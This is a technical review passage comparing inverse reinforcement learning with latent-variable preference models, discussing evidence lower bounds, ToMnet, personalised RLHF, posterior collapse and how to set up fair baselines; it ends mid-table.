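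For the newcomer's two tiled trips, p(D) is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, and its logarithm is −0.89. With the decoder fixed at the true tile rates, different encoders would give the following values.

| Encoder's probability of "careful" | E[ln p(D given z)] | KL from the prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.41 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 0.9 | −0.65 | 0.37 | −1.02 |
| 0.988 | −0.26 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
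| 1 | −0.21 | 0.69 | −0.90 |

The expected log-likelihood is higher when the encoder puts more probability on values of z that explain what the person did. Maximising this term alone would make the encoder certain, since the term is highest at a probability of 1. The KL term penalises departures from the prior, and after two trips the added penalty for certainty is slightly larger than the gain in expected log-likelihood. The bound is highest at 0.988, the probability given by Bayes' rule, where it equals ln p(D). In general, the bound falls below ln p(D) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior, so raising the bound also makes the encoder more accurate.

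Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train on a version of this bound in which the encoder receives some of a person's choices and the decoder predicts another. The bound still holds because the derivation works for any distribution q. The training task now also matches the way the model is used. As is common, they multiply the KL term by a weight. A low weight lets the encoder depart further from the prior.

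### Decoding into actions or into a reward

Whether a latent-variable model needs to infer a reward depends on what its decoder outputs. An action decoder takes z and the situation and returns a probability for each action. It learns from examples how different people act, so it doesn't need planning, transition dynamics or an assumption about how reward leads to choice.

A reward decoder takes the latent variable z and an option and returns a number for how much the person wants that option. A choice model, usually the Boltzmann formula, then converts these numbers into choice probabilities. This is still reward inference, with a different reward for each value of z, and IRL can use latent variables in the same way. If a model with a reward decoder learns a person's preferences quickly, that is evidence for learning from many people, not for leaving out the reward.

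The same type of data can train different types of decoder. Comparisons of pairs of trajectories usually train a reward, but Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use many users' comparisons to turn each value of z into a policy. A higher-level policy then combines these policies to carry out new tasks. The hidden variable z can also describe a prompt instead of a person. Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Preference Coding*, infer z from the prompt given to a language model, so that a maths question and a request for a story call for different mixtures of qualities in the reply. They leave differences between people to later work.

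### Predicting actions from past behaviour

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early action decoder. It predicts the moves of artificial agents in 11-by-11 grids that contain walls and four objects. One part of the network summarizes an agent's past episodes in an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that serves as z. Another part processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third combines the outputs of the first two with the current state and returns probabilities for the agent's next move. Most versions have no explicit prior or KL term, so training only reduces the log-loss of the predictions, and the network's weights capture whatever the agents have in common.

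The simplest agents ignored the grid and chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. In one population nearly every agent had a single favourite move, and in another most agents varied their moves. By Bayes' rule, seeing an agent step left once should raise the probability that its next move is left from 0.2 to 0.96 in the first population, but only to 0.25 in the second. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 agents from each population they tried, and its predictions were close to the Bayesian ones.

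Each of the other agents had a favourite among the four objects and planned the best route to it. The network was given up to ten single moves by an agent, each from a different grid, and its forecasts for a new grid improved with every extra move. Even without any past moves, it did better than chance, because any agent in a corner has to leave it. When the experimenters restricted the embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, although the network had never been trained on their rewards. An action decoder can evidently learn to represent something like a reward if that helps it predict actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning".

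In a variant of this experiment, a fifth of the agents received 50 times the usual penalty for each step, so they generally went for the nearest object. The network could distinguish these agents from the others after seeing one past episode. If the agent had made a long detour to the orange object, the network predicted that it would seek out orange again from anywhere in the new grid, whereas a short walk to the green object led the network to predict that the agent would again take whatever was close.

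The hardest test used agents that were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw only nearby cells and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents, then saw four past episodes of each of 120 new agents of the same kinds and predicted their moves.

| What the network used besides the current state | Log-loss per move, new agents |
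|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.12 |
| The current episode so far | 0.98 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.73 |
| Past episodes, with embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.62 |

Guessing evenly among the five moves would score 1.61. The last row shows that giving the network the wrong agent's embedding removed all its advantage over guessing, so the network relied heavily on the embedding. A learned decoder can also predict agents' mistakes without being told about them. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would keep heading for the old location.

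All of these agents were artificial. The table compares versions of one network, so it shows how much four past episodes improve a forecast but not how many episodes IRL would need to forecast equally well.

*Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) includes an IRL baseline in an experiment with human demonstrators. People guided a robot arm that carried a pepper shaker across a table laid with crockery, cutlery and glasses. Each demonstrator played one of three types of user. Careful users kept away from every object, normal users avoided only cups, and aggressive users took the shortest path. The demonstrators showed paths that suited their type and paths that did not, and the paths were labeled accordingly.

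The model compresses a picture of the table into 15 numbers and describes each path by two more, the coordinates of a point that sets the path's curve. A classifier predicts whether the path is acceptable for a given type of user. The training objective combines the two terms of the evidence lower bound, applied to the picture, with a penalty for wrong predictions. With 20 training tables for each type, accuracy rose from 72 per cent with one path per table to 99 per cent with nine. The model also learned what matters to each type. For a normal user, adding a glass to the table lowered the share of random paths classified as acceptable from 62 to 48 per cent, while adding a bowl, a plate or cutlery made almost no difference.

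Angelov and colleagues report that IRL, their baseline, "needs much more information in order to create an appropriate policy". This claim that IRL needs more data is about an actual experiment, but it is weak evidence for the models in this section. The quoted sentence does not quantify the difference. The hidden variables in their model describe the table and the path, while the experimenters supply the user's type as a label, so the model does not have to infer it. The model also evaluates finished paths rather than predicting actions, and it learns from labelled bad examples as well as good ones.

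### Inferring a person's reward from comparisons

Poddar and colleagues' method, Variational Preference Learning, does infer a latent variable z for each user, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The user picks the option they prefer in each of a few pairs. The encoder turns these answers into a distribution over z, and the decoder gives each option a reward that depends on z. The Boltzmann formula then converts the difference between two options' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one of them, as it did for the two coffee routes.

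The usual alternative fits one reward to everybody. Lin and Brown prove that once one group's share of the comparisons passes a threshold, the fitted reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does, even where minorities disagree. In their simulations, where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the fitted reward still favoured safe trajectories, on which everyone agreed, but overrated those the majority liked.

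Poddar and colleagues tested their method on text with simulated users. In a dataset about pets, all users like birds best and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats. In two harder datasets, one with two users and one with four, each user judges a chatbot's replies by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The figures below are the shares of comparisons that models built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted correctly.

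| Test comparisons | One reward for everyone | Reward that depends on z |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Chatbot replies, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot replies, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The test suits the method because the experimenters removed the pairs of replies on which all users agreed. With two users, a single reward could therefore do little better than chance. When they trained both models on just one kind of user, the accuracies were 77.0 and 77.2 per cent, so the latent variable made little difference.

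In the four-user case, the encoder used two to eight answers. How much a few answers reveal depends on the questions, since asking about birds and rabbits reveals nothing about cats and dogs. The method can select the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty about z the most. In simulated control tasks, this required half as many questions as random selection to reach the same performance. The method still beat the single reward when a quarter of a user's answers were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers contained no information and the two performed equally well.

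### When the model ignores the hidden variable

The evidence lower bound does not force the decoder to use z. If the decoder predicts the same behaviour for everyone, the encoder's best output is the prior for everyone, which makes the KL term zero. If the encoder always returns the prior, z carries no information about the person, so the decoder does best to ignore it. In this state, called *posterior collapse*, the model still trains and its forecasts may look reasonable, but they are the same for every person.

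If each coffee carrier in the training data makes only one trip, collapse doesn't lower the log-likelihood. Half of all trips are over the tiles, so a collapsed model that predicts 0.5 for everyone averages a log-likelihood of −0.69 per person. The correct two-type model also averages −0.69, because data with one trip per person look the same whether or not types exist. With two trips per person, the collapsed model averages −1.39 and the correct one −1.16, so maximizing likelihood now favors a model that uses z.

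Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Variational Preference Learning can collapse. They measured the share of *active units*, the numbers in z whose average value changes noticeably from one user to another. When four types of user judged chatbot replies, the share was zero for both language models at all three KL weights they tried. They suggest this happens because noisy answers about long texts are hard to compress into z, which makes z unreliable early in training, and because a decoder that sees the full prompt and reply can predict fairly well without z.

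The KL penalty doesn't seem to fully explain the collapse. With two types of user, the method collapsed only at the lowest of the three weights, where the penalty for using z was smallest. Poddar and colleagues had set the weight to zero for their own chatbot experiments, which left only the expected log-likelihood in the objective.

Kim and Kim used a simple test for collapse. They gave the encoder a user's comparisons and the same comparisons with every answer reversed, which represented an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder returned the same distribution for both sets, while a working one returned distributions whose means had opposite signs and whose variances were nearly identical.

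Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, builds this pattern into training. An extra penalty pushes the two means towards opposite signs and the two variances towards each other. A series of learned transformations then reshapes the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution, and the decoder learns to rely more on z when z is informative. The penalty and the transformations work best together. On the four-type data, adding the penalty to the transformations raised accuracy from 59.1 to 62.1 per cent and the share of active units from 11 to 94 per cent. The table gives accuracies for the larger of the two language models, which has eight billion parameters.

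| Test comparisons | One reward for everyone | Variational Preference Learning | Swap-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Chatbot replies, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot replies, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

These accuracies are not comparable with those in the 2024 paper, because the data and language models differ. The table's two-type row shows that avoiding collapse isn't enough to improve predictions. In that row, 91 per cent of the units in Variational Preference Learning were active, yet the method predicted no better than a single reward. The encoder distinguished between users in a way that didn't help to predict their choices.

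The gain also shrinks when there are fewer comparisons per user. With up to eight comparisons per user, the swap-guided version of the smaller language model beat a single reward by about four and a half points on the four-type data. When Kim and Kim used only two to four, the lead fell to 1.2 points, with scores of 58.1 and 56.9 per cent.

Gong and colleagues note that making z discrete, a choice from a fixed set of codes instead of a list of real numbers, can also reduce collapse and makes z easier to interpret. The careful and hurried types are a discrete variable with two values.

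### What the model needs from other people

Predicting a new person's choices from a few observations requires many observations of other people. ToMnet was given only four past episodes of each new agent, but it was trained on two million batches of 16 examples, drawn from the behaviour of 120 agents. Kim and Kim used about 111,000 training samples for their four types of user. The data must also show which choices came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues consider this the only extra requirement of their method compared with fitting a single reward, and think it is easy to meet when each person answers a batch of questions. But they had to simulate their users because there was no large dataset of real people with conflicting preferences.

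The new person must also resemble the people in the training data for the model to predict their choices well. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this by training ToMnet on one population of random agents and having it predict the behavior of another. ToMnet was most accurate on the population it had trained on, and a network trained on a mixture of two populations learned a prior that covered both.

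The coffee model's predictions get worse with more trips for a newcomer who takes the tiles half the time. Before any trips, the forecast of 0.5 is exactly right and the expected log-loss is 0.69. Each trip then shifts probability towards one of the model's two types, careful or hurried, neither of which fits. The expected loss is 1.05 after five trips and climbs towards 1.20 with more, because the model puts nearly all its probability on one type. The quick counter, which has no types, has a loss of 0.75 after five trips and gradually returns to 0.69.

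## What a fair comparison with IRL requires

IRL makes a good baseline for a latent-variable preference model because researchers know it well and both methods can learn from the same recorded trips. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists predicting another agent's behaviour as one of IRL's two main uses, with examples including taxi routes, pedestrians and perimeter patrols. IRL also produces an explicit account of what the person wants. If a latent-variable model predicts better, the difference is the accuracy lost by using IRL to get that account.

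The result also depends on the researcher's choice of the version of IRL, the features in its reward, the test situations, the score and the data each method receives.

### Setting up the baseline

The choice of IRL version alone can determine whether a new method beats the baseline. On the Pittsburgh taxi routes, a new method that predicted 77 per cent of the distance correctly would beat maximum margin planning but lose to maximum entropy IRL.

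The choice of features matters at least as much. When states are continuous, as with positions and speeds, the raw state variables are not rich enough to serve as features, and "which features are good is not known in general" (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024). Their paper, *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generates polynomials of the state variables and uses an algorithm to select from them. If a researcher picks the features by hand, the comparison tests that choice along with IRL.

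If the reward modelled for the coffee walker has a feature for metres but none for carpet, IRL can still fit the original kitchen perfectly with *a* = −1.1, which describes someone who likes walking. In an office where the tiled route is 4 metres long and the carpeted route is 6, that model gives the carpeted route a probability of 0.9, but someone with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2 would take it about once in 500 trips. The failure comes from the feature list, and adding carpet would give IRL a chance to forecast correctly. The opposite mistake is to simulate people whose reward is a weighted sum of certain features and then give IRL exactly those features, which nobody can do for real people.

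Most versions of IRL also need the transition dynamics. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a correct model of movement can help. The study simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 destinations, and compared two methods of predicting the destination from part of the path. The baseline was *inverse planning*, a close relative of IRL that infers a destination instead of reward weights. It starts from how often the pedestrian went to each place on past trips, then updates these probabilities after every step with a Boltzmann formula that gives higher probability to steps towards the destination. The simulated pedestrians took nearly the shortest path, so the formula was nearly correct, and Doering and colleagues treat the baseline as an approximate upper bound on accuracy.

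The other method was a neural network that used 15 past trips to infer what a pedestrian wants and which places the pedestrian believes are open. It had no model of movement, but it learned from 2,040 trips on which the simulator had labelled the pedestrians' desires and beliefs. The table gives the share of destinations each method predicted correctly.

| Share of path seen | Pedestrians | Inverse planning | Neural network |
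|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | In the training data | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | In the training data | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| 60% | In the training data | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| 100% | In the training data | 93.1% | 55.6% |
| 50% | New | 40.4% | 36.1% |

The largest gap, when 100 per cent of the path is observed, has little to do with preferences. The path then includes the destination, but the network does badly because it averages over every point, which dilutes the last one. Halfway along the path, the network is slightly ahead for pedestrians it trained on and about four points behind for new ones. Someone could argue for either method by choosing which row to report.

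Withholding something a method needs also distorts the comparison. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) compared their model with InfoGAIL, an imitation method that normally uses a simulator and a true reward signal. Many real settings offer neither, so they ran an offline version of InfoGAIL. It correctly predicted 26 per cent of decisions in a scheduling task, compared with 96 per cent for their own model. This result is useful to someone who has no simulator, but it doesn't show how much data InfoGAIL needs when it is used as intended.

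A comparison can be unfair to latent-variable models in the same way when they are the baseline. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares its method with three earlier ones that learn from many users. Two of these, including Variational Preference Learning, came from research on language models, and the third assumed that a robot could keep asking for comparisons during training. The paper adapted Variational Preference Learning in three ways. An adapted method could score poorly because of the adaptation, and one way to check is to run the adapted version on the original task.

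### Choosing the test and the score

The simplest test uses trips from the same kitchen that were withheld from training. It favours methods that copy habits, such as a tally of past trips. A test in a new office favours methods that have learned why the person chose each route. Arora and Doshi warn that because IRL can generalise, researchers are tempted to train it on fewer demonstrations, which can make the inferred reward less accurate. Enough demonstrations for a familiar kitchen may therefore be too few for a new one.

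Arora and Doshi discuss several scores for IRL, each with its own weakness:

- **Distance between the inferred and true rewards.** Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, yet it increases this distance. Two rewards can also be close overall but lead to very different behaviour because they differ in a few important states.
- **Agreement between policies.** This counts the states in which the inferred and true policies differ, but a single wrong action can ruin the task.
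- **Loss of value.** This is how much less of the true reward a person would get by following the inferred policy. It ignores harmless differences, but only someone who knows the true reward can calculate it.
- **Share of demonstrated actions matched.** This needs only the recorded behaviour.

These scores can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose the coffee walker's true weights are *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.2. Method A infers *a* = −0.88 and *b* = 0.44, the values that the maximum entropy steps reached earlier. Method B infers *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. The table compares the two methods in the original kitchen and in an office where the 4-metre and 6-metre routes are both tiled.

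| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original kitchen | 90% | 90% |
| Log-loss, original kitchen | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cosine similarity to the true weights | 0.23 | 0.996 |
| Log-loss, all-tiled office | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| Reward lost by taking the inferred best route, all-tiled office | 2 | 0 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of weights point in the same direction. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. By this score, method B has almost recovered the true reward, while method A gets most of it wrong. Yet in the original kitchen, where accuracy doesn't distinguish the two methods, method A makes better forecasts because it gets *b* − 2*a* exactly right.

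The choice of score matters much less when a simulation has a known reward and the method recovers it almost exactly. In a firefighting simulation, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the inferred weights and the share of trajectory pairs that the learned model ranks correctly. For an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on two values, the method inferred 0.201 and 0.800 and ranked 99.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. It was this accurate even on random trajectories, although it had learned from demonstrations of good behaviour.

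Several of these scores cannot be used to compare IRL with a latent-variable model, because a model with an action decoder has no reward to compare with the true one. Both methods forecast actions, so researchers can compare their log-loss on held-out actions, even for real people whose true reward is unknown. A study should report log-loss separately for familiar and new situations, because a different method does better in each of the table's two log-loss rows.

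### Counting the data

A fair comparison reports the trips needed from the new person separately from the trips needed from everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a latent-variable model trains on 10,000 trips by other people and then needs 2 trips from each newcomer, while IRL needs 20 trips from each newcomer and none from anyone else. The latent-variable model needs 18 fewer trips per newcomer, so its total is lower only from the 556th newcomer onwards. But a company that already holds the 10,000 trips would have fewer trips to collect from the first newcomer onwards.

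IRL can use other people's data too. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains on demonstrations of earlier tasks so that a few demonstrations are enough to infer the reward in a new one. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) does this with a reward function that takes a latent variable as input. Both methods still infer a reward, so if one of them beats IRL trained from scratch, the result isn't evidence against inferring a reward.

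A fair comparison should also account for the labels each method needs. One earlier method splits each person's reward into a shared part and a part that reflects the person's strategy, but someone has to label every demonstration with its strategy. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) criticises this as expensive and prone to error. In the pedestrian simulation, nobody had to label desires and beliefs because the simulator had created both, but records of real pedestrians don't include these labels.

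A comparison should report who chose the demonstrations as well as how many there were, because even demonstrations from the same person can differ in how informative they are. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a Bayesian IRL method needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from real users than it had needed in simulations. The paper suggests that this was because the users chose informative demonstrations, whereas the simulations drew them at random. The method needed fewer even though, on average, 14 per cent of the users' demonstrations in a grid world and 8 per cent in a driving task were suboptimal. In the driving task, they were suboptimal under a reward function that the users had specified themselves.

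Simulated experience can replace recorded behaviour only if the simulation resembles the people being modelled. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes ToMnet as a demonstration of what standard methods can learn "given enough data and computation". ToMnet's designers could generate as much behaviour as they liked, but a team that wants to predict office workers must either record many of them or rely on a simulation. Many IRL algorithms also use simulated experience in their planning step.

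Unequal data can make a large difference in accuracy hard to interpret. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a latent-variable model that predicts where simulated pedestrians are heading on a campus map with 3,185 points. The paper uses the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. After a quarter of the path, HiVAE scored 0.10, plain inverse planning 0.96 and an extended version 0.89.

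HiVAE was trained on 70,000 trips, including 700 by each pedestrian in the test, while plain inverse planning used only the current path. The extended version of inverse planning uses learned preferences and still performed much worse, so the missing data probably don't explain the whole gap. But HiVAE's score was almost the same with a quarter of the path (0.104) as with 95 per cent of it (0.102), which suggests that in this simulation the first steps are almost enough to identify the destination. Every pedestrian took the exact shortest route, which Doering and colleagues call a key limitation of their data.

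The baseline's score also changed in a second test, in which the pedestrians' preferences changed. Near the end of the path it shifted by 0.84, more than the score of any of the learned networks. Doering and colleagues had expected no effect, because plain inverse planning doesn't use past preferences. The two sets of trips may have differed in something other than preferences.

The table sets out what each method used in these comparisons.

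| Method | Data from the person it predicts | Other training data | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet, on agents trained by reinforcement learning | 4 past episodes and the current one so far | Behaviour of 120 other agents | None about how agents plan |
| Neural network, 24 destinations | 15 past trips and part of the current one | 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians | Labels of desires and beliefs |
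| Inverse planning, 24 destinations | 10 past trips and part of the current one | Trips used to tune one number | Model of movement |
| HiVAE | Part of the current trip | 70,000 trips by 100 pedestrians, including this one | Campus map |
| Plain inverse planning, campus | Part of the current trip | None | Campus map and model of movement |

None of these comparisons gave both methods the same data and the same knowledge of the environment, so none isolates the effect of inferring a reward.

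### DemPref: Bayesian IRL as the baseline

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) compares its method, DemPref, with an IRL baseline in an experiment with real people and a physical robot. DemPref infers a rough reward from one or more demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) reports the same experiment and explains why the method uses both kinds of data. A demonstration is informative about the whole task but often imprecise, while choosing between two trajectories is easier to do well but provides at most one bit of information per answer.

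In simulations, DemPref's inferred reward after one demonstration and 10 comparisons was as close to the true reward as a comparison-only method's was after 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task.

In the experiment, 15 participants trained a Fetch robot to move its arm to a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each participant used two methods. For the baseline, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and Bayesian IRL inferred a reward from them. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison queries. Both methods modeled the reward as a weighted sum of the same features, such as the gripper's average distance from the goal and from the block. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot on each inferred reward in simulation, and the participants watched the physical robot perform the task in a rearranged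 scene.

Palan and colleagues chose these amounts of data so that the two methods would infer a simulated user's reward about equally accurately. They measured accuracy by cosine similarity to the true reward, averaged over the rewards that remained possible under the method. By this measure, four further demonstrations improved accuracy about as much as 15 comparisons.

The participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref in future (*p* = 0.02 for both), but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, so 15 queries meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. Comparing methods only by the number of queries leaves out this time.

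Palan and colleagues give two explanations for IRL's poor performance. Many participants struggled to steer the arm, and IRL learned only from their demonstrations. IRL also overfitted to the training scene, often putting too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test scene the block stood closer to the robot, and in many cases the IRL-trained robot did not try to reach the goal because the penalty for passing the block outweighed the reward for getting there. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would fix this overfitting. DemPref was much less affected by the same features and single training scene.

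More demonstrations might not have helped. In a simulated version of the reaching task, DemPref learned more slowly when it started from three demonstrations than from one. Good demonstrations are hard to produce for this task even in simulation, and several poor ones made the method more confident in the wrong reward.

This experiment compares two kinds of evidence about one person's reward. It doesn't test latent-variable preference models, because neither method learns from other people. It also tests each method at only one budget, which gives a single point on each learning curve.

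The participants rated whether the robot did what they wanted, not how well a model predicted their behavior. What people want can differ from what they would do themselves. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drove. A model that predicted those drivers perfectly would score well on log-loss, but a car that copied its predictions would drive more aggressively than they wanted.

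### The missing learning curves

The most direct evidence would be a graph of error on held-out actions against the number of demonstrations from a new person, with one curve for IRL and one for a latent-variable preference model. No published study appears to include one. The two pedestrian studies plot performance against the share of the current path given to the model, which measures how quickly a model predicts one trip's destination, not how quickly it learns a person's preferences.

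Rabinowitz and colleagues measured part of the latent-variable curve. They gave one version of ToMnet zero to five complete past trajectories per agent, and its predictions improved with more trajectories, but they did not run IRL on the same agents.

Paleja and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison in their scheduling research because they score both kinds of method on the same actions. Their model is a decision tree built as a neural network. It takes the current state and a short list of numbers that describes the person, and returns a probability for each action. For a new person, it starts with the training group's average numbers and updates them after each observed action, while the rest of the network stays fixed. One of their baselines follows an earlier method that sorts people into clusters and applies IRL to each cluster.

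The tests used a taxi task with three locations, in which 70 decision rules collected from people generated the trips, and a simulated scheduling task with 20 jobs. The table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Taxi | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with personal numbers | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| Cluster first, then learn each cluster | 76.2% | 5.0% |
| One model for everyone | 76.2% | 5.0% |
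| Similar tree without personal numbers | 76.7% | 52.4% |

The clustering baseline did no better than a single model for everyone, and its score on the scheduling task was no better than picking one of the 20 jobs at random, so it evidently learned nothing useful there. Paleja and colleagues point out that its IRL step needs a model of the environment and that each cluster gets only a fraction of the data. But when they explain the results, they describe the baseline as training a policy for each cluster and do not mention a reward, so it may not have inferred one.

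On the taxi task, the tree without personal numbers scored about the same as the clustering baseline, so most of the 12-point advantage probably comes from modelling the differences between people, which an IRL method could also do. Paleja and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their own model on the scheduling task, but compared it with the baselines at only one data set size. Their results therefore don't show how many more demonstrations the clustering baseline would need to reach 88 per cent, or whether it could reach that score at all.

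## Learning one person from scratch or from many

Without a direct comparison, the claim that IRL needs more demonstrations rests largely on an argument about what each method knows before it sees a new person act. The argument has three premises:

1. Standard IRL starts each person with a broad prior over rewards.
2. A latent-variable preference model starts with a narrow prior, which it has learned from other people.
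3. A narrower prior needs fewer observations to produce an accurate forecast, if it contains the truth.

It follows that IRL needs more demonstrations from each new person, as would any method that starts from scratch, whether or not it infers a reward. One way to test the argument is therefore to give IRL a narrow prior too and see whether the gap closes.

### The argument in coffee trips

The quick counter makes exactly the same forecasts in this kitchen as Bayesian IRL with a broad prior. It starts as if it had already recorded one trip each way, which amounts to treating every tile rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Because the tile rate is a logistic function of *b* − 2*a*, the equivalent prior over *b* − 2*a* is bell-shaped and centred on zero, with 90 per cent of its probability between about −2.9 and 2.9.

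After n trips, t of them over the tiles, the quick counter's forecast is (t + 1)/(n + 2). After two trips, both over the tiles, that is 0.75, while the two-type model predicts 0.89. The quick counter needs seven trips in a row over the tiles to reach 0.89.

A method that starts from scratch has to estimate the tile rate. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n trips is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a standard error of 0.05 when p is 0.9 requires 0.09/0.0025 = 36 trips. Those trips give an estimate of about 2.2 for the reward difference *b* − 2*a*, with a standard error of 0.56. The two-type model only has to distinguish a rate of 0.9 from a rate of 0.1, and each tiled trip multiplies the odds on "careful" by nine. The two rates have already been estimated from other people's trips, which requires at least 36 trips for each type at the same precision.

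This head start holds only on average. A careful newcomer has a 0.19 probability of crossing the carpet at least once in the first two trips, and in that case the two-type model predicts 0.5 or less.

The size of the advantage depends on how many numbers a method has to estimate. If a model fits k numbers freely and can represent the person correctly, a standard approximation for large n puts its expected log-loss per choice about k/(2n) above the minimum after n choices. These numbers can be reward weights or latent variables. The quick counter fits one number, and after 40 trips its loss is 0.011 above the minimum, close to the predicted 0.0125. A reward with 22 weights, like the one for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, would need about 1,100 choices from one person to come within 0.01 of the minimum. If people differ in only two ways, and the model has learned which two, about 100 choices are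 enough.

The first premise isn't always true, because hand-picked features also narrow the prior. A reward that can depend only on metres and carpets excludes nearly everything a person might care about. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about older IRL methods, whose designers built in knowledge of the task by choosing a few features. The original argument is strongest when the reward is a neural network that scores raw images, since such a network can represent a vast number of rewards that match nobody's preferences.

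### A newcomer of neither type

The third premise requires the prior to contain the truth. The two-type model's prior does not include a person who takes the tiles half the time, so more trips made its forecasts for that person worse.

The model's forecast depends only on the difference between the person's numbers of tiled and carpeted trips. If the counts are level, it predicts 0.5. A lead of one tiled trip gives 0.82, and a lead of two or more gives at least 0.89. For someone who chooses evenly, the counts are level after 10 trips in about a quarter of cases, and in all the others the model predicts at least 0.89 or at most 0.11. After 100 trips they are level in only 8 per cent of cases. The difference keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the forecast keeps switching from one extreme to the other.

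A small change to the prior fixes most of this. Suppose the model gives 45 per cent of its prior probability to each type and the remaining 10 per cent to the quick counter's broad prior. After two tiled trips it predicts 0.88, about 0.01 lower than without the change. If a newcomer's first 20 trips split evenly, the broad part of the prior gets more than 99 per cent of the probability, and the forecast is close to 0.5.

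Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, follow a similar strategy in a simulated household task. A person hands a robot one object at a time, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person corrects any mistake. A large network, trained on many simulated users, supplies the starting parameters of a small reward model, which then learns from each correction by logistic regression. At first, the robot placed objects for new users more accurately than it did with a small model that lacked this training. With further corrections, it performed about as well as a large network that kept retraining on each user, while using a fraction of the computation. This held whether users' preferences were stable or drifted. Newman and colleagues added the updates because they expect real people's preferences to fall outside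 any training population or to drift out of it.

### The same IRL with and without a learned prior

In the coffee kitchen, Bayesian IRL makes exactly the same forecasts as the two-type model when the IRL prior is narrowed to two equally likely rewards, one implying a tile rate of 0.9 and the other a rate of 0.1.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the same idea on harder problems. Its method, MandRIL, applies maximum entropy IRL to a neural network. It trains on many earlier tasks to find good starting parameters, so that a few adjustments based on a few demonstrations of a task produce a reward that makes other demonstrations of that task likely. For simple linear models, making only a few adjustments is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on the starting parameters, but for deep networks this is only a loose approximation.

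In the first set of experiments, an agent crossed a map to reach one object while avoiding two others and keeping to certain kinds of ground. The network inferred the reward from the pixels of the map and a few demonstrated paths. The researchers then rearranged the objects and measured how much true reward an agent would lose by following the inferred reward. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. The same IRL algorithm, started from random weights, overfitted when it had few demonstrations but matched MandRIL with 20 or more. Two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input, much as an encoder does, did worse than IRL from scratch, even though they had trained on the earlier tasks.

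The second set took place in simulated houses, where the agent had a first-person view. Each task was either to go to an object or a room, or to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The researchers trained MandRIL on 1,004 tasks and gave every method five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that each method completed.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Going, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
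|---|---|---|---|---|
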